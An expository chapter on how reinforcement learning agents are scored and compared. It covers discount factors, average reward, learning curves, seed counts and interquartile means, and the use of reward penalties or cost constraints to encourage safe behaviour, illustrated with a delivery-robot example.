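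*Planning or Learning* (2026) has a case closer to safety, in which an agent schedules maintenance for several assets and pays a fixed cost whenever one fails. The agent was trained with DQN, which estimates the return of each available action. With a discount factor of 0.99 and continuous observations, it let an average of 6.0 assets fail whether a failure cost 100 or 5,000. Its total cost rose from 8,134 to 37,534, exactly the increase expected from six failures at the higher cost, so the total is an undiscounted sum. The average number of failures dropped, to 5.7, only when a failure cost 10,000. Training at 0.999 led to much the same behaviour. *Planning or Learning* suggests, as a plausible heuristic rather than a proof, that the discount doesn't match the task's horizon. Some other factor probably contributes too, since making the effective horizon ten times longer changed so little.

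### Averaging over every step removes the discount

All the scores so far use the return from the start of an episode. Suppose instead that an agent's task never ends, and that we average the discounted return Gₜ from every step t over a very long run.

Consider how often a single reward rₖ gets counted. It enters Gₖ with weight 1, the return from one step earlier with weight γ, the return from two steps earlier with weight γ², and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ). The rewards near the start of the run have fewer earlier steps to be counted in, but over a long run this makes no difference. Therefore

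mean of Gₜ over all steps = average reward / (1−γ).

The discount factor now multiplies every agent's score by the same positive number, so it can't affect the ranking. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, state the same identity in terms of states. If d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s in the long run, and r(s) is its expected reward there, then

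Σ d(s) r(s) = (1−γ) Σ d(s) V_γ(s).

Suppose the delivery robot starts a new delivery as soon as the last one ends, whether in success or in a crash. On average, an attempt on the short route earns a reward of 0.98 and takes 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 10 = 19.8 steps, so the average reward is 0.98/19.8 ≈ 0.0495 per step. The long route earns 1/40 = 0.025 per step. The discounted returns, averaged over every step, are 4.95 for the short route and 2.5 for the long route at γ = 0.99, and 49.5 and 25 at γ = 0.999. The short route's average is about twice the long route's at any γ.

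The undiscounted return per episode was higher for the long route, so removing the discount does not by itself settle which robot is better. The ranking also depends on whether we count per delivery attempt or per step. Counting per step favours the short route here because the robot restarts immediately after a crash, so it loses only one parcel and ten steps of work. If each crash also put the robot out of action for D steps, the short route's average reward per step would be 0.98/(19.8 + 0.02D), and the long route would win once D exceeded 970.

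The identity holds only if returns continue through restarts. An easy mistake is to end each return at the end of its own episode and then average over all visited steps, which makes the ranking depend on γ again. The short route then scores higher at γ = 0.99 (0.901 against 0.828) but lower without discounting (0.990 against 1.000).

### The case against discounting in continuing tasks

Naik and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, argue that discounting is the wrong objective for continuing tasks, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre, where the agent runs indefinitely without resets. Their paper builds on Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook of the field.

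The usual definition of an optimal policy requires its discounted return from every state to be at least as high as any other policy's. Such a policy always exists when the problem is small enough for the agent to store a separate action for each state. In larger problems, the agent has to use a neural network or another approximation that cannot represent every policy, so improving its behaviour in one state may worsen it in another. Suppose policy A has a return of 5 from the warehouse and 3 from the street, while policy B has 4 and 6. Neither is at least as good as the other from both states, so we can't use the definition to choose between them.

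To choose between them we need a single number, so we must decide how much weight to give each state. The averaged discounted return weights states by how often the agent *starts* there. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much importance to the early part of an unending task, and that the agent may never return to its starting states. If we instead weight states by how often the agent visits them in the long run, we get the average reward, by the identity above, and γ no longer affects the ranking. Naik and colleagues argue that any other weighting adds information that was not part of the original task. They conclude that researchers should maximise average reward in continuing tasks and treat γ, if they use it at all, as a setting of the algorithm.

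The identity does not guarantee that an agent trained with a given discount factor will maximise average reward. Naik and colleagues give an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, for an immediate reward of 1, and going right, for a reward of 2 after five steps. If both loops take five steps and the 2 arrives on the last step, going right earns 0.4 per step and going left earns 0.2. But an algorithm that picks the action with the higher discounted return will go right only if 2γ⁴ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.84. The identity concerns the average over all the states a policy visits, whereas the algorithm compares actions in one state at a time.

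Training with γ very close to 1 avoids this problem in theory, because in any finite decision process there is a threshold above which the discounted-optimal policy stays the same and also maximises average reward. Naik and colleagues reply that the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent doesn't know in advance, and that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) makes much of the same argument and adds that over long horizons the difference in value between good and bad actions can become too small to detect with an approximation.

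Some of these difficulties have partial answers. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that discounted methods do much better in continuing tasks if they subtract the average reward from every reward, and that the improvement grows as γ approaches 1. The identity suggests why. At γ = 0.999, an agent with an average reward of 1 has an average discounted return of 1,000, and the critic has to learn that large constant along with the small differences that decide which action is better. Subtracting the average reward removes the constant. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) addresses the threshold itself, aiming to find policies with the best average reward by solving discounted problems. This is attractive partly because the discounted update is a contraction, while the corresponding update for average reward is not. Both papers support using the discount to find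 policies, which Naik and colleagues never ruled out, but neither helps justify a discounted score.

Defending the score requires rejecting one of the premises, which is reasonable in many applications. Rewards may be worth more when they come sooner, as with money that earns interest. In that case γ is part of the task, and the owner wants the early part of the agent's life to count for more. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) offers a justification from decision theory for a somewhat more general form of discounting.

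Giving extra weight to the starting states may also be justified. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) notes that the discounted objective depends on where the agent starts and the average reward does not. This dependence is a nuisance for a thermostat that runs for years, but it is reasonable for a robot that leaves the same depot every morning. Even Naik and colleagues allow that a chosen weighting of states could be useful in some applications.

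Finally, γ may be the probability of surviving each step, in which case the task is not a continuing one. This justifies discounting only if the real task can end at random and the simulator leaves that out. If the simulator already ends episodes at random, discounting for the same risk counts it twice.

Early rewards do not affect the average reward over an endless run, so a single early disaster lowers the discounted return but not the average reward, however large the penalty.

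### When a discounted score is justified

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, call discounting problematic in environments that have no inherent notion of it. Discounted scores can be judged by the same criterion. Discounting is justified when γ comes from an interest rate, a measured risk of termination or a published problem definition that all competitors share, but not when it is simply copied from the learning algorithm's configuration file. If evaluators would change the scoring discount from 0.99 to 0.999 because a better algorithm trained well at 0.999, the discount was not part of the task.

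Most episodic benchmarks use an inherited discount factor. Their returns are finite without discounting, and designers who care about speed can reward it directly, as Li and colleagues did with a bonus for remaining steps.

An operator who does want a discount for the delivery robot can calculate γ from the trade-off she would accept. Suppose she would accept losing at most one parcel in 200 to get the others 20 steps sooner. Then γ²⁰ = 0.995, so γ ≈ 0.99975. At that value, the long route wins, because the short one loses four parcels in 200. Choosing γ = 0.99 would mean accepting the loss of up to 36 in 200.

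## Comparing how well agents learn

The scores so far measure finished policies. Researchers who develop learning algorithms also want to know how fast an algorithm finds a good policy, how much reward it loses while learning, and whether a second training run would do as well. They usually look at a learning curve, which plots the agent's return against the number of training steps.

Suppose two algorithms each train a delivery robot for 100,000 steps. The quick learner earns nothing for the first 10,000 steps and then has a return of 0.70 in every episode. The slow learner earns nothing for the first 40,000 steps and then has a return of 0.80. The slow learner ends with the better policy, but its return averaged over training is 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48, compared with 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 for the quick learner. If both trained for more than 250,000 steps, the slow learner would also have the higher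 average.

### What a learning curve shows

To score the final policy, we stop the learning and run test episodes, as before. The main mistake to avoid is reporting the highest point of the curve instead of its end. Part of a curve's movement is chance, so its maximum usually overstates how well the agent performs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found a case where this changed a ranking. CURL, an algorithm for learning Atari games from little play, seemed to beat an older one called DER, but CURL's published score relied on a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

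The area under the learning curve reflects how fast an agent learns. Dividing that area by the number of steps gives the curve's average height, which *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) calls the return rate. In the paper's example, an agent learns to find the goal of a small maze. By the end, its return fluctuates between about 0.84 and 0.86, but its return rate is 0.827 because the average includes its early wandering.

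They put steps rather than episodes on the horizontal axis, because otherwise an agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode could seem to learn faster than one that finishes its first episode in 100 steps. On their plot, each step carries the return of the episode it belongs to, so short episodes get little weight. For example, a robot that has learned the short delivery route crashes in 2% of its episodes, but those episodes get only 1% of the weight because they contain only 1% of the steps.

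The reward lost while learning is easier to see on a different plot. Poole and Mackworth, in *Evaluating RL Algorithms*, another section of their textbook, add up all the rewards received so far and plot this total against the number of steps. They read three things from it:

- The slope at the end shows how good the policy is once learning has settled.
- The minimum shows how much reward the agent gives up before it starts to improve.
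- The zero crossing shows when the agent has earned back the cost of learning.

For example, if an agent loses 0.5 per step for 1,000 steps and then earns 0.25 per step, its cumulative reward falls to a minimum of −500 and returns to zero at step 3,000.

The minimum and the zero crossing depend on where the designer sets zero. If we added 0.5 to every reward in this example, the total would never fall below zero, although the agent's behaviour would be the same. Poole and Mackworth accordingly limit these two readings to tasks that have both positive and negative rewards, where breaking even means something. The delivery robot earns only zeros and ones, so its total never dips, however many parcels it loses while learning. (Violations during training need a record of their own.)

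The slope also needs careful interpretation. Poole and Mackworth plot four runs of a simple learning agent that makes exploratory moves 20% of the time for 100,000 steps and then stops exploring. Until it stops, the slope reflects those moves as well as the policy. The plot also totals undiscounted reward, while the agent learns to increase discounted reward, so the training and scoring discounts differ again.

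The deployment determines whether the final policy or the reward earned during learning matters more. If the agent can learn safely in a simulator first, the owner cares about the final policy. An agent that learns on the job may never stop exploring, in which case the owner bears the consequences of every mistake. One common error Patterson and colleagues list is measuring performance in separate test episodes, with learning switched off, and then drawing conclusions about an agent that learns on the job.

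### Episodes, seeds, tasks and tuning

A learning curve from one training run depends on luck as well as on the quality of the algorithm. The test episodes vary. The seed also matters, because it fixes the network's initial weights and the agent's random exploration, which determine what data the agent learns from. Patterson and colleagues distinguish an "agent", the product of one training run, from an "algorithm", the procedure that produces it. They compare an agent to one rat in a maze and a fully specified algorithm to a subspecies of rat.

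More test episodes tell us more about one rat. Let s_run be the standard deviation of the scores of agents from different training runs, and s_ep the standard deviation of one agent's returns between episodes. With n training runs and m test episodes for each, the standard error of the algorithm's mean score is

√( s_run²/n + s_ep²/(nm) ).

If s_run = 0.31 and s_ep = 0.39, one training run with 1,000 test episodes gives a standard error of 0.31. A researcher who used only the spread of the 1,000 returns would report 0.012, which is correct for that one trained agent but 25 times too small for the algorithm. Dividing the same 1,000 test episodes equally among twenty training runs reduces the standard error to 0.07. Estimating s_run takes at least two training runs, so with only one she can't tell how much the next run's result might differ, however many episodes she tests.

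Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, demonstrated the effect with TRPO, a learning algorithm related to PPO. They trained it ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test on the difference gave p = 0.0016. Some of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five will show a large difference by chance, but a researcher with only five runs can't tell whether hers are typical.

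The choice of task can matter just as much. Henderson and colleagues also trained four algorithms on four simulated robots, with five seeds each, and obtained these mean returns:

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 1,254.5 | 3,043 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,965 | 2,715 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 3,072 | 2,926 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 214 | 107 |

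DDPG ranks first on HalfCheetah and last on the other three, and the reverse is true of TRPO. Someone who saw only the HalfCheetah results would choose the wrong algorithm for most of these robots. Returns can also be misleading. On Swimmer, a robot that curls up and flails without really swimming earns about 130, which is more than PPO's average.

Different implementations of the same algorithm also give different results. With the same settings, three implementations of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. Some differences between implementations are in defaults that few readers check. For example, Castro points out that two popular libraries end an Atari episode whenever the player loses a life, while two others end it only when the game is over.

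Tuning adds bias as well as noise. Suppose someone tries ten equally good settings and reports the best mean. If the errors are normally distributed, the reported score is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average, and with 100 settings by about 2.5. Testing the chosen setting again with new seeds removes this bias, though that setting may still not be the best one. Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of settings for every algorithm, since a new method can come out ahead just because it had more attempts.

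They also repeated a well-known comparison from 2018, in which an algorithm called SAC beat DDPG on HalfCheetah over five runs. With 30 runs and the settings given in the 2018 paper, SAC scored lower than published and varied more. The mean recovered when they added an opening phase of 10,000 random actions, which was in the code but not in the paper. They came closest to the narrow published spread by keeping only the best five of 30 seeds. They did this only as a test, and call it bad practice. The result doesn't prove that anyone selected seeds in 2018, because five runs can agree by chance. When they tuned DDPG properly and left out the random phase for both algorithms, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better.

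### Seeds, intervals and the interquartile mean

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. Henderson and colleagues asked for more runs, confidence intervals and significance tests, but did not specify how many seeds to use.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much the small samples affect results. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and scored every trained agent on 100 test episodes. Then they repeatedly drew a few runs at random from these to see what a researcher who could do only a few runs might have published. The results varied enough that the wrong algorithm could rank first. They estimated that the usual summary, the median over games, needs about 50 to 100 runs per game before its uncertainty becomes small. Few groups can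 do that many, since even five runs on each of 50 or more games at the standard length take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor.

They therefore looked for statistics that make better use of a few runs. Combining games requires a common scale, and the usual one is

normalised score = (agent's score − random play) / (human's score − random play),

so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 1. (The "human" is the test gamer from the original DQN experiments.) The mean of these scores can depend heavily on one game. Two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues re-examined score above 50 on James Bond. In a set of 55 games, that adds at least 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as human-level play on every game would. The median has the opposite weakness, because it can stay the same even if an agent scores zero on nearly half the games.

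Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores of the runs from all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. They compute its confidence interval with a stratified bootstrap, which works like the earlier bootstrap over test episodes, except that it resamples training runs, separately for each game, and recomputes the IQM each time. Pooling the games helps a lot, because five runs on each of 26 games give 130 scores. With only three runs per game, the intervals are still too narrow.

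Some researchers have proposed fixing the seeds so that everyone gets the same result. Agarwal and colleagues reply that this doesn't show whether the algorithm would do well with other seeds, and that a fixed set may favour some algorithms.

Patterson and colleagues are more sceptical of using few runs. For a single task with roughly normal scores, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean with three runs and 2.3 with ten, so the usual plot of one standard error greatly understates the uncertainty. They advise choosing a confidence level and reporting the corresponding interval instead. Many scores are also far from normally distributed. On a simple navigation task called PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN's training runs end very badly. The probability that ten runs include none of these failures is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%, and the researcher will then overestimate the mean and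 underestimate the spread. In this case, Patterson and colleagues needed about 30 runs to estimate the mean accurately.

Recent work seems to have adopted the intervals more readily than the extra runs. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) describes the stratified bootstrap as a standardised way to report an agent's mean reward. Castro's comparisons (2025) use the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals, but still have five seeds per game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote" and recommends bootstrap intervals, with a correction when a study makes many comparisons. Without the correction, comparing two equally good algorithms on 26 games at the 95% level gives about a 74% chance (1 − 0.95²⁶) of at least one false difference, assuming the games are independent.

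### One failed run in five

Suppose we train two delivery agents with five seeds each and run enough test episodes to know every trained agent's averaged discounted return almost exactly. Agent X scores 0.80, 0.79, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.10. Agent Y scores 0.70 every time. A quarter of five runs is 1.25, which is rounded down to one, so the IQM drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the middle three.

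| Statistic | X | Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.70 | Y |
| Mean of the middle three (IQM) | 0.797 | 0.70 | X |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.70 | X |
| Chance of beating a run of the other agent | 80% | 20% | X |
| Average shortfall below a target of 0.80 | 0.142 | 0.10 | Y |
| Worst run | 0.10 | 0.70 | Y |

Agarwal and colleagues also propose measuring the chance of beating the other agent and the average shortfall. They call the shortfall the optimality gap and normally use a target of 1.0, but allow others. The optimality gap favours Y because it counts the failed run in full and gives no credit for exceeding the target.

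All of these results are very uncertain with only five runs. If we assume normal scores, the 95% interval for X's mean runs from 0.27 to 1.05, and its upper end is more than the robot can earn. A bootstrap avoids the impossible values but depends almost entirely on the one failed run. A resample of five runs leaves out that run with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%, and X is ahead of Y in exactly those resamples.

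The main unknown is how often training fails. If X's good runs score about 0.80 and its failed runs 0.10, X has the higher mean as long as fewer than one run in seven fails. Five runs are too few to tell whether the failure rate is that low. Exactly one failure in five runs would occur about 20% of the time if the true failure rate were 5%, and about 16% of the time if it were 50%.

A reader can't tell from an IQM of 0.797 that anything went wrong. Patterson and colleagues raise this objection, having seen rare, catastrophic training failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some agents flew off and collected huge penalties until the episode reached its step limit. In another task, a few agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. Leaving out such agents gives a cleaner picture of DQN as people expect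 it to behave, but a safety assessor needs to know that training sometimes produces them.

The IQM is easier to defend when it is used across many games, as its inventors intended. Some Atari games are so easy or so hard that they reveal little difference between two algorithms, and trimming reduces their influence. Even then, the IQM shares the median's weakness to a lesser degree, because failures confined to the lowest quarter of the runs don't affect it.

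Whether X's failed run should count against it depends on how the owner will use the algorithm. A company that trains five robots in a simulator can test them all, throw away the bad one and copy a good one to its whole fleet. It would reasonably choose X. If each customer's robot trains itself on site, one customer in five may get the bad one, and Y is the safer choice. (This assumes that the tests can recognise a bad agent, which is harder when an agent fails only rarely.)

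For the second kind of use, Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval, which describes the range of individual agents' scores rather than the uncertainty of their mean. A one-sided version is simple to compute. If we train n agents, the chance that all of them come from the best 90% is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 29. After 29 training runs, we can say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of future agents will score no lower than the worst one we saw. Reporting all five scores for X would take one line and would be much better than reporting a trimmed mean alone. Replacing the failed run with a new seed, which Patterson and colleagues warn against, would be worse than trimming it, because readers couldn't tell that the researcher had left out a run.

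### Which games, and for how long

Castro shows that the choice of games can reverse a ranking even when the statistics are sound. He compared DQN with Rainbow, which adds six later improvements to DQN, and found that which one had the higher IQM depended on the subset of Atari games. This is a problem because many researchers run only some of the games to save computing time, and they don't all pick the same ones. Researchers have tried to find small subsets that preserve the ranking on the full set, but Castro's main advice is to rely less on aggregate scores and analyse each game. He also recommends tuning on one set of games and comparing on another, a practice that has become less common.

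Castro's advice to analyze each game separately is good for understanding an algorithm, but following it loses the main advantage of pooling. Agarwal and colleagues can work with five runs per game because they combine many games, and they warn that a bootstrap on one game with so few runs isn't very useful. Analyzing games separately therefore takes more seeds per game. Without them, the per-game differences are best treated as suggestions to test later.

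Castro also says that rankings of algorithms can be highly sensitive to the length of training. He cites Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, which he co-wrote. It covers about 108,000 training runs of two algorithms on 26 games, but its evidence on training length concerns the ranking of settings, not algorithms. DER, which is Rainbow with settings for short training, was trained for 100,000 steps and for 10 million. The best values of one optimiser setting, a small constant meant mainly to prevent numerical errors, swapped ranks between the two lengths. Rankings agreed even less between games. The ranking of batch sizes was sometimes completely reversed between Kangaroo and Gopher.

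The history of DER is closer to what Castro claims. Rainbow was the leading algorithm on the standard benchmark, in which agents train for 50 million steps. Researchers then introduced a new algorithm, SimPLe, along with a benchmark of only 100,000 steps, on which SimPLe beat Rainbow. Another group adjusted Rainbow's settings for the short benchmark, named the result DER, and beat SimPLe with it. At least part of SimPLe's lead was therefore due to Rainbow's original settings, which suited a run 500 times longer.

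Patterson and colleagues add that a short benchmark may favour algorithms that learn aggressively, at a risk of becoming unstable later. They recommend choosing the run length to fit the question instead of copying it from earlier papers. A short run is enough to support a claim about early learning, but for a claim about the final policy, the curve should have been flat for many steps. Even then, the agent may still improve. The slow learner at the start of this section spent 40,000 steps at zero before it overtook the other agent.

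## Safety counted inside the return

So far, a collision has cost the delivery robot only the reward for that one delivery. A designer who finds this too lenient can add a penalty, which is a negative reward for each violation. If a collision costs p, the averaged discounted return of the short route becomes

0.98γ¹⁹ − 0.02pγ⁹,

because the robot collides at t = 9 in 2% of episodes. The long route still scores γ³⁹. At γ = 0.99, the short route leads by 0.134 before the penalty, and each unit of p takes away 0.0183. The long route therefore scores higher once p exceeds about 7.3. In other words, a collision has to cost more than seven successful deliveries before the safe route wins.

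The threshold changes with the scoring discount. It is about 18.6 at γ = 0.95 and 1.4 at γ = 0.9975, and at γ = 0.999 the long route scores higher even without a penalty. The threshold also changes with the collision rate. If the robot collided in 1% of episodes instead of 2%, the threshold at γ = 0.99 would rise to 15.6.

A penalty also makes the score harder to interpret, because the same score can result from collisions or from slowness. With p = 10, the short route scores 0.627, roughly what a robot would score if it took 47 steps and never collided.

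### When a violation ends the episode

A safety violation can also lower the return without an explicit penalty, if it ends the episode and the agent loses its later rewards. This works like a penalty equal to the return the agent would have earned from that moment on. When the robot collides, the delivery is ten steps away and worth 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. Because the collision ends the episode, the robot loses this 0.90, and the explicit penalty only has to exceed 7.3. If the robot could recover and still deliver on time, the explicit penalty would have to exceed 8.2.

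The size of this implicit penalty depends on what the agent has left to gain. An agent that has already collected most of its rewards loses little by crashing. If the remaining rewards are negative, crashing increases its return. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which every move gives a reward of −1, the goal is two moves away and an unsafe state is one move away. Both end the episode. Going straight to the unsafe state gives a return of −1, while reaching the goal gives −2, so the best policy is to fail as fast as possible. Only a penalty greater than 2 changes this.

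Designers sometimes avoid the problem with an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step before the episode ends. With a bonus of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a walking robot that falls over can lose up to 100 in discounted return. The bonus is largely a safety penalty inside the task reward. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) remove it from three of their simulated robots in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* so that the task reward doesn't implicitly encode the safety objective.

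Even when ending the episode after a violation makes safe behaviour much more rewarding, the agent may not discover it. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tasks in the video game Doom, where the agent sees only the screen and violations have a separately recorded cost. In Precipice Plunge, the agent earns reward for descending into a cave and is injured if it falls too far. In a strict version of the task, any injury from falling ends the episode. PPO, trained without regard to cost, never learned to climb down. It jumped at once and earned a reward of 38. A version of PPO that adjusts the weight on cost during training learned to climb down and earned 194.

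PPO did better in Armament Burden, where the agent carries weapons back to its starting zone. In the strict version, the agent drops everything if it picks up too much weight. PPO learned to avoid the heavier weapons, although its reward did not include the safety cost.

### How delay weakens a penalty

In many tasks, unsafe behaviour is profitable for a while before anything goes wrong. Suppose it earns r_max per step until a violation at step k, which brings the penalty p and ends the rewards. The discounted return is

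r_max (1−γᵏ)/(1−γ) − γᵏp.

Safe behaviour earns r_s at every step for ever, which gives r_s/(1−γ). Safe behaviour has the higher return if

p > [ r_max (1−γᵏ) − r_s ] / [ (1−γ)γᵏ ].

Delay makes the required penalty larger in two ways. The agent has more time to collect rewards before the violation, and the discount shrinks the penalty by γᵏ. With r_max = 1 and r_s = 0, the required penalties are:

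| Step of the violation (k) | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | No discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 173 | 105 | 100 |
| 500 | 15,100 | 649 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 1,720 | 1,000 |

At γ = 0.99, the discount weights halve about every 69 steps, so the required penalty eventually doubles for about every 69 steps the violation is delayed. With rewards of 1, even a penalty of 100 outweighs the gains from unsafe behaviour only if the violation comes within 68 steps.

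The table assumes that safe behaviour earns no reward. If it earns 0.5 per step, violations within the first 68 steps need no explicit penalty, because losing the later rewards is a large enough penalty. A violation at step 500 would still need an explicit penalty of about 7,500.

The formula also assumes that the agent commits itself at the start. If the agent can still turn back at step 490, ten steps before the violation, a penalty of 10.6 is enough to make it do so. The delay that matters for training therefore runs from the agent's last chance to turn back until the violation, but scoring discounts the penalty from the start of the episode, even if the agent could have turned back later. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 at step 500 lowers the episode's discounted return by only 6.6.

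### The case for penalties

Thomas and colleagues turn this point about commitment into a guarantee. They call a state irrecoverable if it isn't a violation yet but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. A car moving too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian is in such a state. They assume a violation always follows within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state. For the car, H is at most the number of steps it needs to stop.

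Their penalty c applies at every step for ever after the violation, and it must satisfy

c > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

Dividing c by 1−γ converts it into a single penalty, which gives the formula above with k = H and r_s = r_min, the lowest possible reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, H = 10 and γ = 0.99, a penalty above 10.6 is enough to make an optimal agent always choose a safe action when one is available, however long the episode lasts. This is a strong result because the designer only has to specify which states are violations and estimate how many steps ahead a violation becomes unavoidable.

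The proof requires a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments but don't test it. They call an action unsafe if the probability of a violation is at least p whatever the agent does next, and they assume that the violation then comes within H steps with probability at least q. To derive the required penalty, they divide by qγᴴ − p. But q can't exceed p, as they note, so this quantity is negative, and raising the penalty makes their condition harder to satisfy. The underlying difficulty is that even a very large penalty hardly separates an action whose risk is just above p from one whose risk is just below it.

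In the experiments, the agent uses a learned model of the environment to simulate ten steps ahead from situations it has already met, so it can learn from falls that happen only in the model. The tests covered four simulated robots with five seeds each, and the penalty was updated from the rewards observed so far. Compared with several safe learning methods that don't use a model, the agent earned similar or higher undiscounted returns with a fraction of the violations. When the penalty was fixed by hand, larger values led to far fewer violations but slower learning.

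Nangue Tasse and colleagues go further and ask whether a reward alone is enough to make an agent safe, without a separate cost or constraint. They consider undiscounted tasks that end either in a goal or in an unsafe state, and they allow randomness. An optimal policy minimises the probability of an unsafe ending, they prove, if the penalty there exceeds

(r_max − r_min) × D/Δ

(or the largest ordinary penalty, if that is greater). D is the longest expected time any policy takes to reach an end. Δ, called controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Each pair of policies has a state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and Δ is the smallest of these differences across all pairs.

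For the delivery robot, D is 40 steps and Δ is 0.02, so the formula gives a penalty of 2,000. That is enough, but the robot needs no penalty, because without discounting the long route already ranks first. The robot is therefore a counterexample to the theorem's further claim that with any smaller penalty the optimal policy will be unsafe, whatever the other rewards are. The formula is better understood as giving a penalty that suffices for every reward function in the given range. In a large environment, some pair of policies will probably differ only slightly in safety, which makes Δ very small and the penalty very large.

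Since D and Δ are hard to measure, Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate its own penalty. The agent tracks the highest and lowest returns it has predicted for any state and uses roughly the difference between them as the penalty for an unsafe ending. This estimate leaves out Δ, and the omission is correct only when every action has a certain outcome. They argue that in a random environment, each accident lowers the agent's predictions and so raises the next penalty.

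The experiment used a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without touching any hazards. A collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. The experiment compared plain TRPO, two algorithms that limit average cost, and TRPO with the learned penalty, over ten seeds. The first three earned high returns but kept colliding. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also gave the lowest return, so ranking the four by return would have put the safest agent last.

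Its developers acknowledge that the method covers only violations that end the episode and treats them all as equally bad, so breaking a vase counts the same as hitting a baby. They also acknowledge that the resulting agents are very cautious. The method is still attractive because it works with any algorithm that predicts returns. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep the same rule in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* and point out that it adds no new settings to tune. Jiang, Mai and colleagues include the accumulated cost in the state and penalise only episodes that break the cost constraint.

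### Two objections to a fixed penalty

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) make the best-known case against penalties in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they argue for constraints on a separate cost instead. They object that nobody can convert a safety requirement into the right penalty before running the algorithm. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

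Suppose an operator requires the delivery robot to collide in at most one delivery out of 200. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 32 would make the short route worthwhile only if its collision rate were below that limit. But that penalty is right only if the long route takes 40 steps. If it took 60, the penalty would have to be 59. To set the penalty, the operator would have to know every alternative route in advance, in which case she could choose the route herself.

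The sufficient penalties of the previous section are safe choices when the goal is to avoid every avoidable violation, but they don't help an operator who accepts a certain rate of violations. They can also be far larger than necessary, which slows learning.

Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty does not ensure safety during training. Even if the best policy under that penalty is perfectly safe, the agent needs time to find it. A robot that learns only from its own experience has to collide before it can receive a penalty, however large the penalty is. On the short route, it would collide about ten times in 500 trips. These collisions don't matter in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues expect more training to take place in the real world. The model used by Thomas and colleagues reduces the number of real violations, though the agent still has to learn the model from experience.

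Like penalties, constraints depend on someone defining the violations correctly. Critics therefore say that the problem of specifying what people want remains, and that constraints only move it from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach a cost function by example, as they can a reward function, and that costs should transfer between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

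HASARD provides evidence for the first objection. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO with the cost subtracted from the reward and tried four weights on the cost, at the easiest level of each task. The resulting costs per episode were:

| Weight | Armament Burden | Volcanic Venture | Remedy Rush | Collateral Damage | Precipice Plunge | Detonator's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.09 | 92.23 | 50.49 | 41.34 | 408.35 | 13.25 |
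| 0.5 | 1.64 | 19.13 | 23.06 | 33.23 | 399.14 | 10.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 6.00 | 6.03 | 24.60 | 2.29 | 6.37 |
| 2.0 | 0.04 | 2.12 | 0.03 | 8.55 | 1.20 | 0.20 |

The same change in weight affects the cost very differently from task to task. On Precipice Plunge, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 hardly changes the cost, but raising it to 1.0 nearly eliminates the cost. On Collateral Damage, where the agent fires rockets at moving enemies near bystanders, the cost falls much more gradually. At a weight of 2.0, the agent earned almost no reward on Armament Burden, Remedy Rush or Detonator's Dilemma, so its costs there were probably low because it had stopped attempting the tasks.

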